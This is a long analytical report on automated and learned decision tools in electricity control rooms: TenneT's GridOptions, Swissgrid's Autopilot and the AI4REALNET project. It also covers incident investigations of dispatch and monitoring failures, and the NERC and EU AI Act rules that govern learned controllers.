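For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) spent two half-shifts observing eight operators in TenneT's control room. In one episode, the loading of a grid element rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator prepared a backup plan. When the loading reached 120%, he tested two switching plans in a simulation, but neither relieved the overload enough. The GridOptions tool presumably had little to offer, since the forecasts ran only every one to three hours and had not shown the congestion. Feedback on its proposals would not have covered this situation, in which the operator's own judgement mattered most.

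Koster also found that operators sometimes knowingly run the grid for a while in a state where losing one component would load others to 100–120%. They allow overhead lines slightly more leeway than underground cables, because air cools the lines better. A learner trained only on the recorded flows might underestimate how much operators value N-1 security. As with short-term line ratings, engineers would have to write any exceptions they permit into the safety layer's limits.

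### Letting operators constrain the search

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes the help from GridOptions as one-way, because the tool sends operators information and recommendations but they can't send anything back. The paper proposes letting operators add constraints and rerun the search in a way that suits the time available.

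After an unplanned outage, an operator could restrict the search to one region, limit it to less than five minutes, and ask for a plan that would survive another loss. Earlier in the day, the operator might notice that one substation's configuration appears in most of the effective strategies, hold that configuration fixed, and ask for the best configuration of a second substation. The day before, when weather forecasts differ, the operator could test the strategies found for one forecast against another.

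The proposal is based on two sessions in which operators thought aloud while they worked, and the study does not measure whether the new design improves decisions. One obstacle is that the first version takes an hour to run its calculations, which is far too long after an outage. LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, reports that even the calculations for Europe's regular intraday security analysis took longer than the process allowed.

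In this design, a constraint guides one search and is not used for training. If TenneT stored the constraints, they would probably make better training data than approvals, because each one identifies the part of a plan that the operator wanted to keep or change. TenneT would still need to record the operator's reason, such as a repair crew working at the substation that day.

In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed topologies to operators and asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for optimisation programs. The team includes staff of TenneT and the Belgian-German company Elia Group.

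This is very close to collecting preference feedback, except that people write the rules instead of leaving a learner to infer them. Britain's system operator is taking this approach for batteries behind congested lines. Written rules work less well for matters of degree, such as how much extra loading is acceptable to avoid one more switching action. Fitting a reward model to comparisons might help there, within the limits the rules set.

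### Swissgrid's path from adviser to autopilot

Swissgrid has to correct any difference between generation and consumption in Switzerland. It can use secondary reserve, which responds automatically but is expensive, or call on tertiary reserve in advance if it expects an imbalance. Its Autopilot tool forecasts imbalances and prices and activates tertiary reserve early. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, this keeps the secondary reserve available for critical situations.

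The tool began as several master's theses and then became an adviser that few people used. In the company blog post *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner recalls the operators asking why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. The prototype was also time-consuming to use. After some frank discussions, Swissgrid brought a team of interns into the control centre, who helped raise the usage rate. Operators, developers and market specialists then agreed to try the tool, aiming for the highest possible usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the adviser became an automatic tool in regular operation.

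According to Swissgrid's balancing roadmap, the company has used the optimiser since May 2024 and has run it in autopilot mode since April 2025. Operators oversee it and regularly check and categorise the results, but they do not approve each activation.

Swissgrid's press release *2025 financial year* (2026) says the Autopilot activates energy automatically only "up to a certain threshold", but doesn't give the number. Larger activations presumably need an operator. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025*, however, describes the tool as making recommendations, which fits its earlier form better than its present one.

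Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the Autopilot as a combination of machine-learning models and optimisation. The learned parts probably include the forecasting models, which can be trained on past outcomes, while the optimisation minimises cost. This design doesn't need operators' preferences. The operators' categorised results could in principle serve as feedback, but Swissgrid has not described any retraining on them. The advertisement also mentions short development cycles on the live system, so engineers have to test changes as carefully as the original tool.

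### Why the usage rate doesn't measure preference

A campaign to increase use can distort fitted scores, as hurried approvals can. If the share of cases in which operators follow the adviser rises from 20% to 80% after interns arrive to help, the adviser's Bradley-Terry score rises from −1.39 to +1.39, even if neither the advice nor the operators' opinion of it has changed. These percentages are invented because Swissgrid has not published its usage rates.

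The low rate at the beginning is equally hard to interpret, because some operators doubted the advice while others may have had no time for a slow tool. Once the Autopilot acts by itself, the rate is close to 100% by design, so the informative events are when an operator intervenes or switches it off.

### Savings, and what happens when the forecast is wrong

Swissgrid estimates that the Autopilot saved about €20 million in 2025, but does not explain the calculation in its press release. The company's procurement costs for its regulated business fell by CHF 222 million that year. Swissgrid attributes the fall mainly to better procurement processes and the Autopilot, although the Autopilot's estimated savings are less than a tenth of it.

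Other changes make a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Neon, an energy consultancy, describes a temporary price limit of €1,000 per megawatt-hour that applied to some secondary-energy bids from 3 March to 28 December 2025, nearly the whole period in which the Autopilot was running. This limit could have lowered costs even without the Autopilot. Swissgrid also began publishing provisional imbalance prices within 30 minutes in the second quarter, which gave market participants a faster signal to correct their own imbalances. A more convincing estimate would compare the Autopilot's response to each imbalance with what operators would have done at the same prices.

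Neither the Autopilot's cost savings nor the 100% grid availability Swissgrid reports for 2025 is good evidence of safety, since the grid would very likely have been available without the tool. More useful figures would be the number and size of wrong activations and how often operators had to step in, but Swissgrid has not included these in its public accounts of the tool.

Balancing is nevertheless a sensible place to start with automation, because another layer of control can correct many of the mistakes. If the Autopilot forecasts a shortage of 100 MW and activates that much tertiary energy, but the real shortage is only 60 MW, the secondary reserve must absorb a surplus of 40 MW. Swissgrid pays for energy it didn't need, but the grid stays in balance as long as enough secondary reserve is available. A threshold on automatic activation helps keep errors small enough for the reserve to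 absorb. A wrong topology action can overload a line at once, and no comparable layer of control is there to correct it.

### Reinforcement learning and the AI4REALNET project

Swissgrid lets its Autopilot, which has learned components, act on its own, but does not describe it as reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in Europe, most reinforcement-learning projects for transmission grids are still limited to advising operators or running in simulation.

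A survey for NESO found topology-optimisation tools partly developed and operational at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, with documented cost reductions of up to $100 million. Most are basic tools that support the control room. According to the project's summary, only a handful of companies are in the early stages of implementing machine learning, and the current tools NESO examined are still in test environments or have a limited supporting role. In Germany, one of *InnOpTEM*'s four approaches to topology optimisation is a team of reinforcement-learning agents. Operators and planners contributed requirements in workshops, and for now the approaches mainly support human decisions.

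Developers in China have reported connecting reinforcement-learning voltage control to a live control centre. That would be a closer precedent for giving a learned policy authority over the grid. It would be evidence about preference training only if the reward reflected operators' judgements as well as measured quantities such as voltages and losses.

AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, comes closest to the proposed method. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include TenneT and the French grid company RTE. One of its aims is for people and AI to learn from each other. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an official summary of progress up to September 2025, lists an imitation-learning agent for "preference-based decision-making" and work on inferring rewards from behaviour. The summary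 places the agent under multi-objective learning, so the preferences may be weights on those objectives rather than judgements collected from operators.

The project has also drawn up a test plan with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios. The measures include trust, workload and the ability to recover from simulated attacks and failures. CORDIS reports that an imitation-learning agent outperformed reinforcement-learning baselines, but gives no results from trials with working operators.

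Bessa's *AINETUS* presents the project's open-source platform, which combines a grid simulator, reinforcement-learning agents, a program that predicts when an agent will fail, and a screen where operators can adopt suggestions. The partners planned to integrate the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. LF Energy says the platform extends operators' judgement rather than replacing it. A later experiment on this platform could measure what the GridOptions evaluation left out, by including some bad suggestions and checking whether the failure predictor helps operators notice them.

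### Authority, feedback and evidence compared

| | GridOptions | Optimizer Autopilot | AI4REALNET's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Proposes strategies, and operators decide and act | Activates energy alone, up to a threshold | Suggest actions on a simulated grid |
| Method | Flow calculations and search | Machine-learning models and optimisation | Reinforcement and imitation learning |
| Known use of operator feedback | Shortlist and display | Discussions about obstacles to use, support with the roll-out | Mutual learning is an aim |
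| If the advice or action is wrong | Operators can reject it | Operators keep an overview, and secondary reserve can correct small errors | No effect on a live grid |
| Published results | Lower calculated line loading, ratings from three to eight operators | Estimated savings without a published method | Simulations and test protocols |

The Autopilot has the most authority, but its task needs operators' preferences least, because balancing energy has a price, forecasts can be checked within minutes, and the cheapest adequate choice is usually a good one. Preference feedback could add more to GridOptions, which handles trade-offs with no agreed price, such as loading against switching. TenneT leaves those decisions to people. A preference-trained controller would handle these harder trade-offs with more authority than GridOptions has, and neither company has tried that.

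Swissgrid may already hold useful data for a first step. For about 11 months, its optimiser advised operators, who still made the decisions. If the company kept the forecasts and prices from that period, analysts could compare each recommendation with what the operator did and with the imbalance that followed. They would have to separate out the shifts when interns were helping. The cases in which operators ignored the advice and turned out to be right would show what the program was missing and whether it could learn that from feedback.

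## Incident reports: how automated dispatch and control have failed

Swissgrid has not published how often its Autopilot activates the wrong amount of energy, and few grid companies release such figures. Serious failures do lead to official investigations, which describe what the automation did, what operators could see and how long they took to find the cause.

Nearly all the systems in these investigations were conventional programs that engineers wrote rule by rule, and none is known to have been trained by reinforcement learning or on operators' preferences. In every case below, we can therefore only infer whether feedback gathered beforehand could have taught a system the right response.

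| Mechanism | Case | How long the fault lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | Frozen readings on four lines, Europe, 2019 | 44 hours |
| Wrong input to a dispatch program | Faulty transformer readings, Australia, 2021 | About 20 minutes |
| Wrong input to a dispatch program | Frozen solar estimate, Western Australia, 2024 | Nearly 6 days |
| Loss of monitoring tools | Failed alarm software, Ohio, 2003 | Almost 2 hours, until the blackout |
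| Automatic equipment that responds wrongly or not at all | Voltage control and generator disconnections, Spain, 2025 | About 90 seconds from first disconnections to collapse |
| Fault after an update | Wrong reserve requirements, Australia, 2022 | 65 minutes |
| Fault after an update | Forecasts set to zero, Australia, 2025 | 30 minutes |

### Four frozen measurements

On 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed between two substations on the German–Austrian border. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), an investigation by the association of European transmission companies, gives the sequence:

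1. At 13:25, new readings for four cross-border lines stopped reaching TenneT's German control centre. The equipment sent a reading only when the value changed, so a dead line looked like a steady flow. The last value, an export of 723 MW, stayed in the system.
2. German wind output then fell from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the real flow on the four lines reversed to an import of up to 330 MW.
3. TenneT's automatic generation control was now counting up to about 1,000 MW of exports that did not exist. It lowered generation until its own area appeared balanced, which left the European grid short of power.
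4. Frequency across continental Europe ran about 0.03 hertz low on average.
5. At 21:02 on 10 January, many power plants changed output at once because market schedules change on the hour. Frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006. An automatic scheme in France cut 1,250 MW of industrial demand within five seconds and 1,700 MW within thirty.
6. TenneT's staff corrected the readings at 09:37 on 11 January.

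Almost all of Europe's fastest reserve was in use at 21:02, so another large failure could have forced wider cuts.

Operators had no alarm for this kind of fault. Amprion and Swissgrid, which monitor frequency for continental Europe, noticed the deviation about 20 hours after it began. They added up all the companies' area control errors and got a positive total, which was inconsistent with low frequency. At least one company's data had to be wrong, but finding the source took almost another day. At 17:00, TenneT's staff compared the controller's first and second readings for the lines, which matched because the equipment had copied one frozen value into both. At 23:00 they phoned their neighbours to compare flows. These also matched, because the staff were reading from other meters that still worked. The staff found the error the next morning by comparing the controller's inputs with the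 flows in their network calculations.

The industry association Eurelectric (2019) disputed the report's emphasis. It considered the frozen measurements the actual cause and objected that the main recommendation concerned the hourly schedule changes, for which market participants would be responsible. Both appear to have mattered, since the lasting deviation accounted for roughly 0.06 hertz of the shortfall of about 0.19 hertz at the worst moment. The evening would still have been bad without the frozen readings, though in a familiar way, and the schedule change may have exposed those readings sooner.

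Preference feedback would probably not have taught the German controller to respond correctly. When frequency is low but an area's own control error is zero, the shortage is normally in another area, and the right response is to let that area correct it. An operator rating the controller's behaviour during those 44 hours would have seen zero control error and approved, so a learner would have received many favourable labels for making the problem worse.

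One operator decision was worth learning from. The Serbian control centre had planned to disconnect a 300 MW pumped-storage unit that was generating, but kept it running because frequency was low. A control policy could learn that caution from a log that recorded the frequency next to the changed plan, but it could not learn from that log how to find a frozen meter. An automatic comparison with an independent measurement could find one within minutes.

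Small, persistent frequency deviations continued after this fault ended. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* describes measures that grid companies took afterwards to prevent and detect them, but ENTSO-E's annual report on frequency control attributes continental Europe's missed quality target in 2023 to such deviations.

### Wrong inputs to a dispatch program

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs dispatch programs that set generator outputs every five minutes. It publishes unusually detailed reports on intervals in which a program used clearly wrong data.

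AEMO's *Incorrect SCADA values at Dederang Terminal Station* (2021) describes a dispatch failure caused by bad readings in SCADA, the system that collects measurements from the grid and lets operators send commands. On 17 June 2021, the grid company AusNet was replacing metering equipment on large transformers in Victoria, with permission to work on one piece of equipment at a time. At about 12:10, alarms flagged suspect readings. AEMO's staff typed in replacement values for some of them, but further bad readings reached the dispatch program. The program uses these readings to apply a limit that keeps one of the transformers from overloading, and it began to reschedule power stations across several states to meet that limit.

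| Five minutes ending | Victorian price (A$ per MWh) | Planned flow from Victoria to New South Wales (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | 185 | −11 |
| 12:15 | 204 | 29 |
| 12:20 | 15,000 | 113 |
| 12:25 | 1,398,663 | 307 |
| 12:30 | 15,515 | 548 |

By 12:30 the program was set to send 548 MW from Victoria, where power seemed extremely expensive, to New South Wales, where the price was −$1,000. Staff replaced the remaining bad readings at 12:29. They then replaced the prices for all four intervals with those from 12:10, but the generators had already received their instructions.

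The earlier stuck-meter example showed how a safety layer can allow a dangerous action. Here, a limit based on bad readings forced the program to take unnecessary actions. A preference-trained controller restricted to a feasible set would have had the same problem, because the bad readings would have removed good actions before the controller could rank them.

Operators' responses could even have trained a controller to do the wrong thing. If they had rejected the plan to export 548 MW and the log had not marked the readings as false, the data would have shown operators refusing to relieve an overloaded transformer. The right response was to distrust the reading, and a controller can learn to do that only if its designers have included it among the possible actions. This is an inference, but it suggests that any feedback log should save the quality flags that come with the measurements.

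A longer-lasting failure occurred in Western Australia in September 2024, when a computer fault froze the estimate of rooftop solar output at 1,906.3 MW for nearly six days, according to AEMO's *Annual Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2024). The dispatch program used this estimate to calculate how much reserve the grid needed, so its calculations included almost 2 GW of rooftop solar output even in the middle of the night. Any operator would have recognised that as absurd, so feedback could have taught a controller to ignore the estimate if operators had been shown it. AEMO's remedies included a tool that gives the control room a better view of this input. A rule that solar output must be zero at night would be simpler and need no training.

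In April 2025, another frozen reading, this one from a battery, distorted Western Australian dispatch data for more than a day (AEMO, *Affected Dispatch Interval Report*, 2025).

### Monitoring tools that stop working

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US–Canadian task force traced its start to northern Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy lost its alarms at 14:14. The screens still displayed data, so operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup took over, but the stalled alarm program was transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the servers without telling the operators that alarms were missing.

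Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines supplying the Cleveland area sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, although each was carrying less than its rated load. Operators received phone calls about trouble on their lines but trusted their screens more, and took almost an hour and a half to realise that their computers were at fault. At about 16:06 another major line disconnected because its relay responded to heavy load and low voltage as if to a short circuit. The failure then spread across the region within minutes.

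The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid and provides the starting point for N-1 calculations. Early that afternoon the estimator gave poor results because it lacked the status of a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn its automatic runs back on. After someone noticed the runs were off, a second missing line status kept the estimator from working until shortly before the final collapse.

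The task force named causes well beyond software, including FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its failure to recognise the deteriorating conditions, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate support from the regional coordinators.

AEMO's *Final Report* (2021) describes how AEMO lost a whole monitoring system for about 55 minutes on 24 January 2021, in an outage that affected every region of the eastern Australian market. Control rooms in Brisbane and Sydney should have been able to cover for each other, but according to AEMO's *Preliminary Report* (2021), a bug in the process that copies data between servers affected both. The backup in Ohio and the second reading at TenneT had similarly shared the fault they were meant to cover.

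Ordinary feedback on dispatch plans would not have prepared a controller for these events, since operators giving it would have assumed that the displays worked. In simulator sessions, operators could face a silent alarm failure and say when they would stop trusting the screen. Their answers might be used to train a controller to hand over when data goes stale. In Ohio, however, the best evidence came from phone calls, which a controller limited to grid measurements would never receive. Both points are inferences. A timer that sounds when the alarm program stops responding would address much of the problem without any learning.

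### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The automatic equipment at fault in the Iberian blackout was spread across many power plants. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity supply, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

The European expert panel had set out the sequence in a factual report in October 2025. During the half hour before the blackout, power flows swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators damped the swings, partly by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. Voltages on the main grid were still within their permitted range a few minutes before the collapse.

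At 12:32, generators began to disconnect. Some had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and led more plants to disconnect. Many solar and wind plants could not counteract the rise because they ran with a fixed ratio of reactive to real power. For example, a plant producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 units of reactive power absorbs only 12 when its output drops to 60 MW, even though the grid may then need it to absorb more. As generation fell, frequency dropped and automatic schemes disconnected customers. Disconnecting customers is the standard remedy for low frequency, but it tends to raise voltage further.

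According to ENTSO-E's (2026) summary, the panel's final report attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid output reductions, generator disconnections, and uneven ability to stabilise the grid. Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* describes how these led to rapidly rising voltage and cascading disconnections.

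Spanish accounts from June 2025 were more pointed and conflicted with each other. The government's investigation concluded that the grid company, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few conventional plants to control voltage and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. It also concluded that plants with a duty to control voltage had not absorbed enough reactive power. Red Eléctrica replied that its planning had been adequate and that the plants' failure to comply was decisive. The European panel had a technical task, which ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes as reconstructing the events and understanding their root causes. The factors the panel lists are compatible with parts of both accounts and do not settle who was most at fault.

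No operator could have given useful instructions during the final seconds, so feedback could have mattered only earlier. Operators asked at 12:25 to rate the measures against the swings would probably have rated them highly, because the swings had stopped. The measures' harmful effect on voltage became clear only later, as with the plan that empties a battery before the evening peak. If operators had seen simulated continuations first, they might have preferred a plan that left more room for voltage to rise. This assumes a simulator that reproduces how hundreds of plants actually respond to high voltage. Where plants did not respond as the rules required, a simulator built from the rules would have shown a safe outcome, and operators would have approved the measures.

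Feedback on day-ahead planning looks more promising. Experienced staff may well have views about how many voltage-controlling plants to keep running on a sunny spring day with low demand, and a policy could be trained on those views. But the government and Red Eléctrica still disagreed about that question after the blackout, so operators might not have agreed on it beforehand.

### Updates that passed their tests

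AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine* (2022) explains what went wrong with a new version of its dispatch program, installed on 10 August 2022 to prevent slow calculations. Staff had tested the new version, moved it to a pre-production system in March and obtained independent certification. They classed the change as "non-functional", meaning that it should not alter any results.

The program calculates many limits by adding several terms, some of which have a default value in case data is missing. The new version calculated only the first of certain shared terms and used the default for the others. In one reserve requirement, a term that should have been close to zero took its default value of 1,100 MW. The formula multiplied it by four, which added 4,400 MW to the apparent requirement. The program scheduled almost five times the usual amount of several reserves and still fell short. Other limits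 relied on a count of conventional generators running in Queensland. The count defaulted to zero for some of them, so the program cut back wind and solar plants as if there were nothing to support the voltage. Together, the faulty limits held back around 1,000 MW of generation, although AEMO found no threat to grid security.

Operators immediately saw limits failing and reserve prices reaching the A$15,500 cap, but nobody had told them about the update because of its classification. They took about 40 minutes to identify it as the probable cause. The automatic check for wrong inputs, which covered energy prices and flows between regions, did not flag the event. Another automatic safeguard, which reruns a dispatch calculation when limits conflict, marked seven of the 13 affected intervals as resolved, but its prices for them were also wrong.

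In August 2025, a faulty software update at a company that supplies output forecasts for wind and solar plants set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero. The plants had no instruction to limit their output and kept generating, while the dispatch program scheduled other generators to supply the same demand. The resulting surplus was about 1,550 MW, according to AEMO's declaration, quoted in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025). Frequency peaked at 50.21 hertz, above the normal limit of 50.15, according to the AEMO report quoted by WattClarity (2025). The fault ended when the supplier withdrew its forecasts and AEMO's own forecasts replaced them. This is the closest case here to a failure in a learned component, since forecasting services often use machine learning, but the stated cause was the software update.

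Similar faults followed other changes. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) describes an April 2022 configuration change that produced wrong reserve requirements in Tasmania. AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2025) records that a control system upgrade in Western Australia sent wrong readings into dispatch in June 2025.

Feedback on the old version of a program cannot reveal a bug in the new one, but it could presumably still help in testing. Engineers could keep cases in which operators firmly rejected a plan and check whether the new version proposes anything similar. AEMO's remedy was similar, in that it added test cases containing the limits that had failed.

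Retraining a policy on new feedback is harder to test than the update AEMO reversed in 2022. AEMO's engineers expected that update to leave results unchanged, so any difference between the old and new versions on the same inputs would have been a warning. Retraining is meant to change the results, so engineers would have to judge which of many differences are errors. They should at least tell the people on shift about every new version and keep the old one ready, because AEMO ended the 2022 fault within minutes by reversing the update.

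### Mistakes that automation could have prevented

People also made serious errors in these events, and more automation would have helped with some of them. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's operators did not disconnect any customers. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. An automatic scheme that disconnected customers when voltage fell too low would not have depended on operators understanding what was happening. The French scheme responded to low frequency in a similar way in 2019, while engineers in several countries were still searching for the faulty meter.

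In a smaller incident in Western Australia on 2 October 2023, control-room staff manually entered the size of the largest sudden loss that the grid had to be ready for, but did not link it to a particular power station. The dispatch program therefore could not consider running that station at a lower output to reduce the need for reserve, and it reported shortages for 17 intervals, or 85 minutes. AEMO retrained staff and changed its procedures. A form that rejected an entry without a power station would have prevented the error. If a learner had treated the manual entry as the operator's preference, it would have learned to hold far too much reserve.

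The automatic check in eastern Australia is a more ambiguous example. AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) reports that the check flagged 616 intervals in 2021. Staff wrongly cleared three that contained incorrect inputs, two of them during the monitoring outage of 24 January. Following the check automatically would have corrected those three. But by AEMO's count only five of the 616 flags were right, so automatic replacement would also have discarded about 600 sets of valid prices. Staff who had learned that nearly every flag was false were much like operators with a nuisance alarm. AEMO relaxed some of the thresholds in 2022 to reduce false flags.

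### Why there is no failure rate

Most incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they describe one failure and don't give the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. They are also written in response to bad outcomes, so they omit errors that reserves absorbed or that an operator corrected before anyone else noticed.

Western Australia is a rare exception. AEMO identified 1,246 affected intervals out of 105,408 in the year to September 2024, or 1.18%. But the percentage depends heavily on the counting rules:

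| Way of counting | Share of intervals |
|---|---|
| AEMO's original count | 1.18% |
| Without the frozen solar estimate | 0.24% |
| Including intervals that AEMO recognised later, minus three false ones | 1.42% |
| Original count, with every interval that used the frozen estimate | 1.83% |

The original count includes only intervals in which the error changed a price by more than 10%, so it omits 683 intervals with the frozen solar estimate. The third row adds 250 intervals from AEMO's lists of later discoveries, although its stated total is 223. Even for the thoroughly documented event at Dederang, AEMO's incident report gives four affected intervals and its annual review gives two. These figures don't measure danger to the grid, because a wrong price is a different kind of harm from an overloaded line.

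A count of events, unlike a count of intervals, doesn't show how long each event lasted. AEMO numbers its declared scheduling errors in the eastern market. The August 2022 fault was number 43, as AER's *Determination and reasons* (2023) notes, and the August 2025 fault was number 73, or roughly ten a year. The August 2025 fault lasted half an hour, while number 60 lasted 43 days, according to WattClarity's *AEMO notifies of Scheduling Error (Incident 60)*. AEMO (2016) describes an earlier error that reduced the output of five wind and solar farms at various times over almost four years before AEMO resolved it.

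Trends are also hard to interpret. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviews failures of monitoring systems, and WattClarity counts two in 2021, six in 2022 and ten in 2023. The systems may have become less reliable, or companies may have started reporting smaller failures after the serious one in January 2021.

Preference-trained controllers have no track record, and a short trial would provide little evidence of how often they fail. If serious failures occur independently and at a constant rate, a year without one shows only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than three a year. Showing that the rate is below one in ten years would take 30 years of operation without a failure, or three years on each of ten similar grids.

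Engineers can learn more by turning the incidents into tests. In a simulator, they can freeze a meter, set 34 forecasts to zero or silence the alarms, repeat each fault thousands of times, and record how often the controller makes the situation worse. The tests give a failure rate for each kind of fault, but they do not measure how often that fault will occur, and they leave out faults that nobody has reported yet.

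## Laws and reliability rules that limit learned controllers

Lawmakers and standards bodies wrote the main control-room rules for people, conventional software or AI in general. None mentions preference feedback, so we have to infer from their wording how they apply to a controller trained on it. A utility that wants to install such a controller has to work out who may make decisions, whether the law treats the system as high-risk, whether the policy may keep learning, and what to record.

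### Who may decide

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States, where a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standard on credentials, PER-003, requires transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas, to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. Uncertified staff may do reliability-related work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who keeps the ultimate responsibility. This provision concerns people such as trainees, but it would also be a sensible model for a new learned controller.

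Two other standards, TOP-001 and IRO-001, require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to keep their areas reliable, either by acting themselves or by issuing Operating Instructions to others. Neither requires a person to approve each action. Automatic generation control has adjusted generators every few seconds for decades under these rules. The standards therefore don't forbid automatic action, but they hold the company responsible for the results, including any overload its controller causes.

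NERC's glossary sets one limit on learned controllers by defining an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. If a learned controller told another company's power station to cut 50 MW, the station could arguably wait until a person confirmed the message, because its duty to comply covers Operating Instructions.

Another NERC standard, PRC-012, covers automatic schemes that protect the wider grid. These schemes detect predetermined conditions and respond by, for example, disconnecting generators or reconfiguring the network. Before a company installs such a scheme or changes how it functions, the reliability coordinator must review it, which can take four months. Automatic generation control is exempt. A learned topology controller would take the same kinds of action, but in conditions that nobody had listed in advance, so it is unclear whether the standard would apply. If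 it doesn't, the controller may face no outside review. NERC should settle the question before anyone builds one.

Rules are stricter at US nuclear plants, where only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power level may be used only with the knowledge and consent of an operator at the controls. A grid controller therefore cannot turn down a reactor the way it turns down a gas plant.

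NERC's papers on AI are more encouraging than its standards but have no legal force. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy, focuses on how AI could improve reliability. A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI mainly as an aid to operators. PJM takes a similar position. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," its chief strategy officer wrote in October (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*), adding that the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

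In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people involved in important decisions, to make sure the AI can fail without disrupting the process, and not to let large language models make safety decisions. The dispatch policy that Tu and colleagues trained on language-model scores would technically meet the last recommendation because it runs without the language model, but mistakes in those scores could still affect what the policy does.

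### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Most of the debate is about what counts as a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and narrowed the definition. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, whatever its provider intended.

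McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists the further condition that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and unregulated at a small local one. National governments had to choose their critical entities by July 2026.

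The European Commission's draft examples for electricity are hard to reconcile. According to McCann FitzGerald, detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions, such as grid stability, is high-risk. But the Commission also describes a system that detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a coming outage, and says it is not high-risk because it only adds to the operator's options. The Commission also says a program that forecasts imbalances under human supervision is not high-risk. It acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability, but reasons that the link between the program and any harm is indirect.

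Those examples date from May 2026, before the amendment, and the imbalance forecast is hard to reconcile with the new rule on systems whose failure is dangerous. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the final version should appear by the end of the year.

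Applied to the designs discussed so far, the rules would probably work out like this, assuming the grid company is a critical entity:

| Preference-trained system | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks dispatch plans that have passed an independent safety check | Not high-risk | It optimises, and the check contains its mistakes |
| Switches lines by itself to relieve overloads | High-risk | It protects equipment, and its failure could cause a blackout |
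| Recommends switching plans to an operator | Unclear | The draft examples point both ways |
| Vetoes another program's unsafe actions | High-risk | Protection is its whole purpose |

In the third case, a system may be high-risk even if an operator is involved. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's view is that human involvement alone does not keep a system out of that category, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

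The first row is based on the assumption that the safety layer makes a bad ranking harmless, but a one-step check can miss a plan that empties a battery before the evening peak. A regulator could therefore conclude that a failure of the ranking endangers people and that the controller is high-risk.

An older recital in the Act, one of the passages that explain its binding articles, adds to the confusion. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this would exempt a controller that the grid could not run without, which is surely the kind that most needs testing. The Commission doesn't seem to read it so literally, since its high-risk examples include AI that adjusts traffic lights.

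None of these duties applies yet. The amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They do not apply in Britain or Switzerland, where Swissgrid's Autopilot already activates balancing energy without approval of each action.

### Oversight, accuracy and feedback loops

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk controller to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act mentions their tendency to trust automated advice too much. It doesn't require them to approve every action, and the oversight measures should suit the controller's risks and autonomy. For a controller that acts every five minutes, an operator who can switch it off may therefore be enough.

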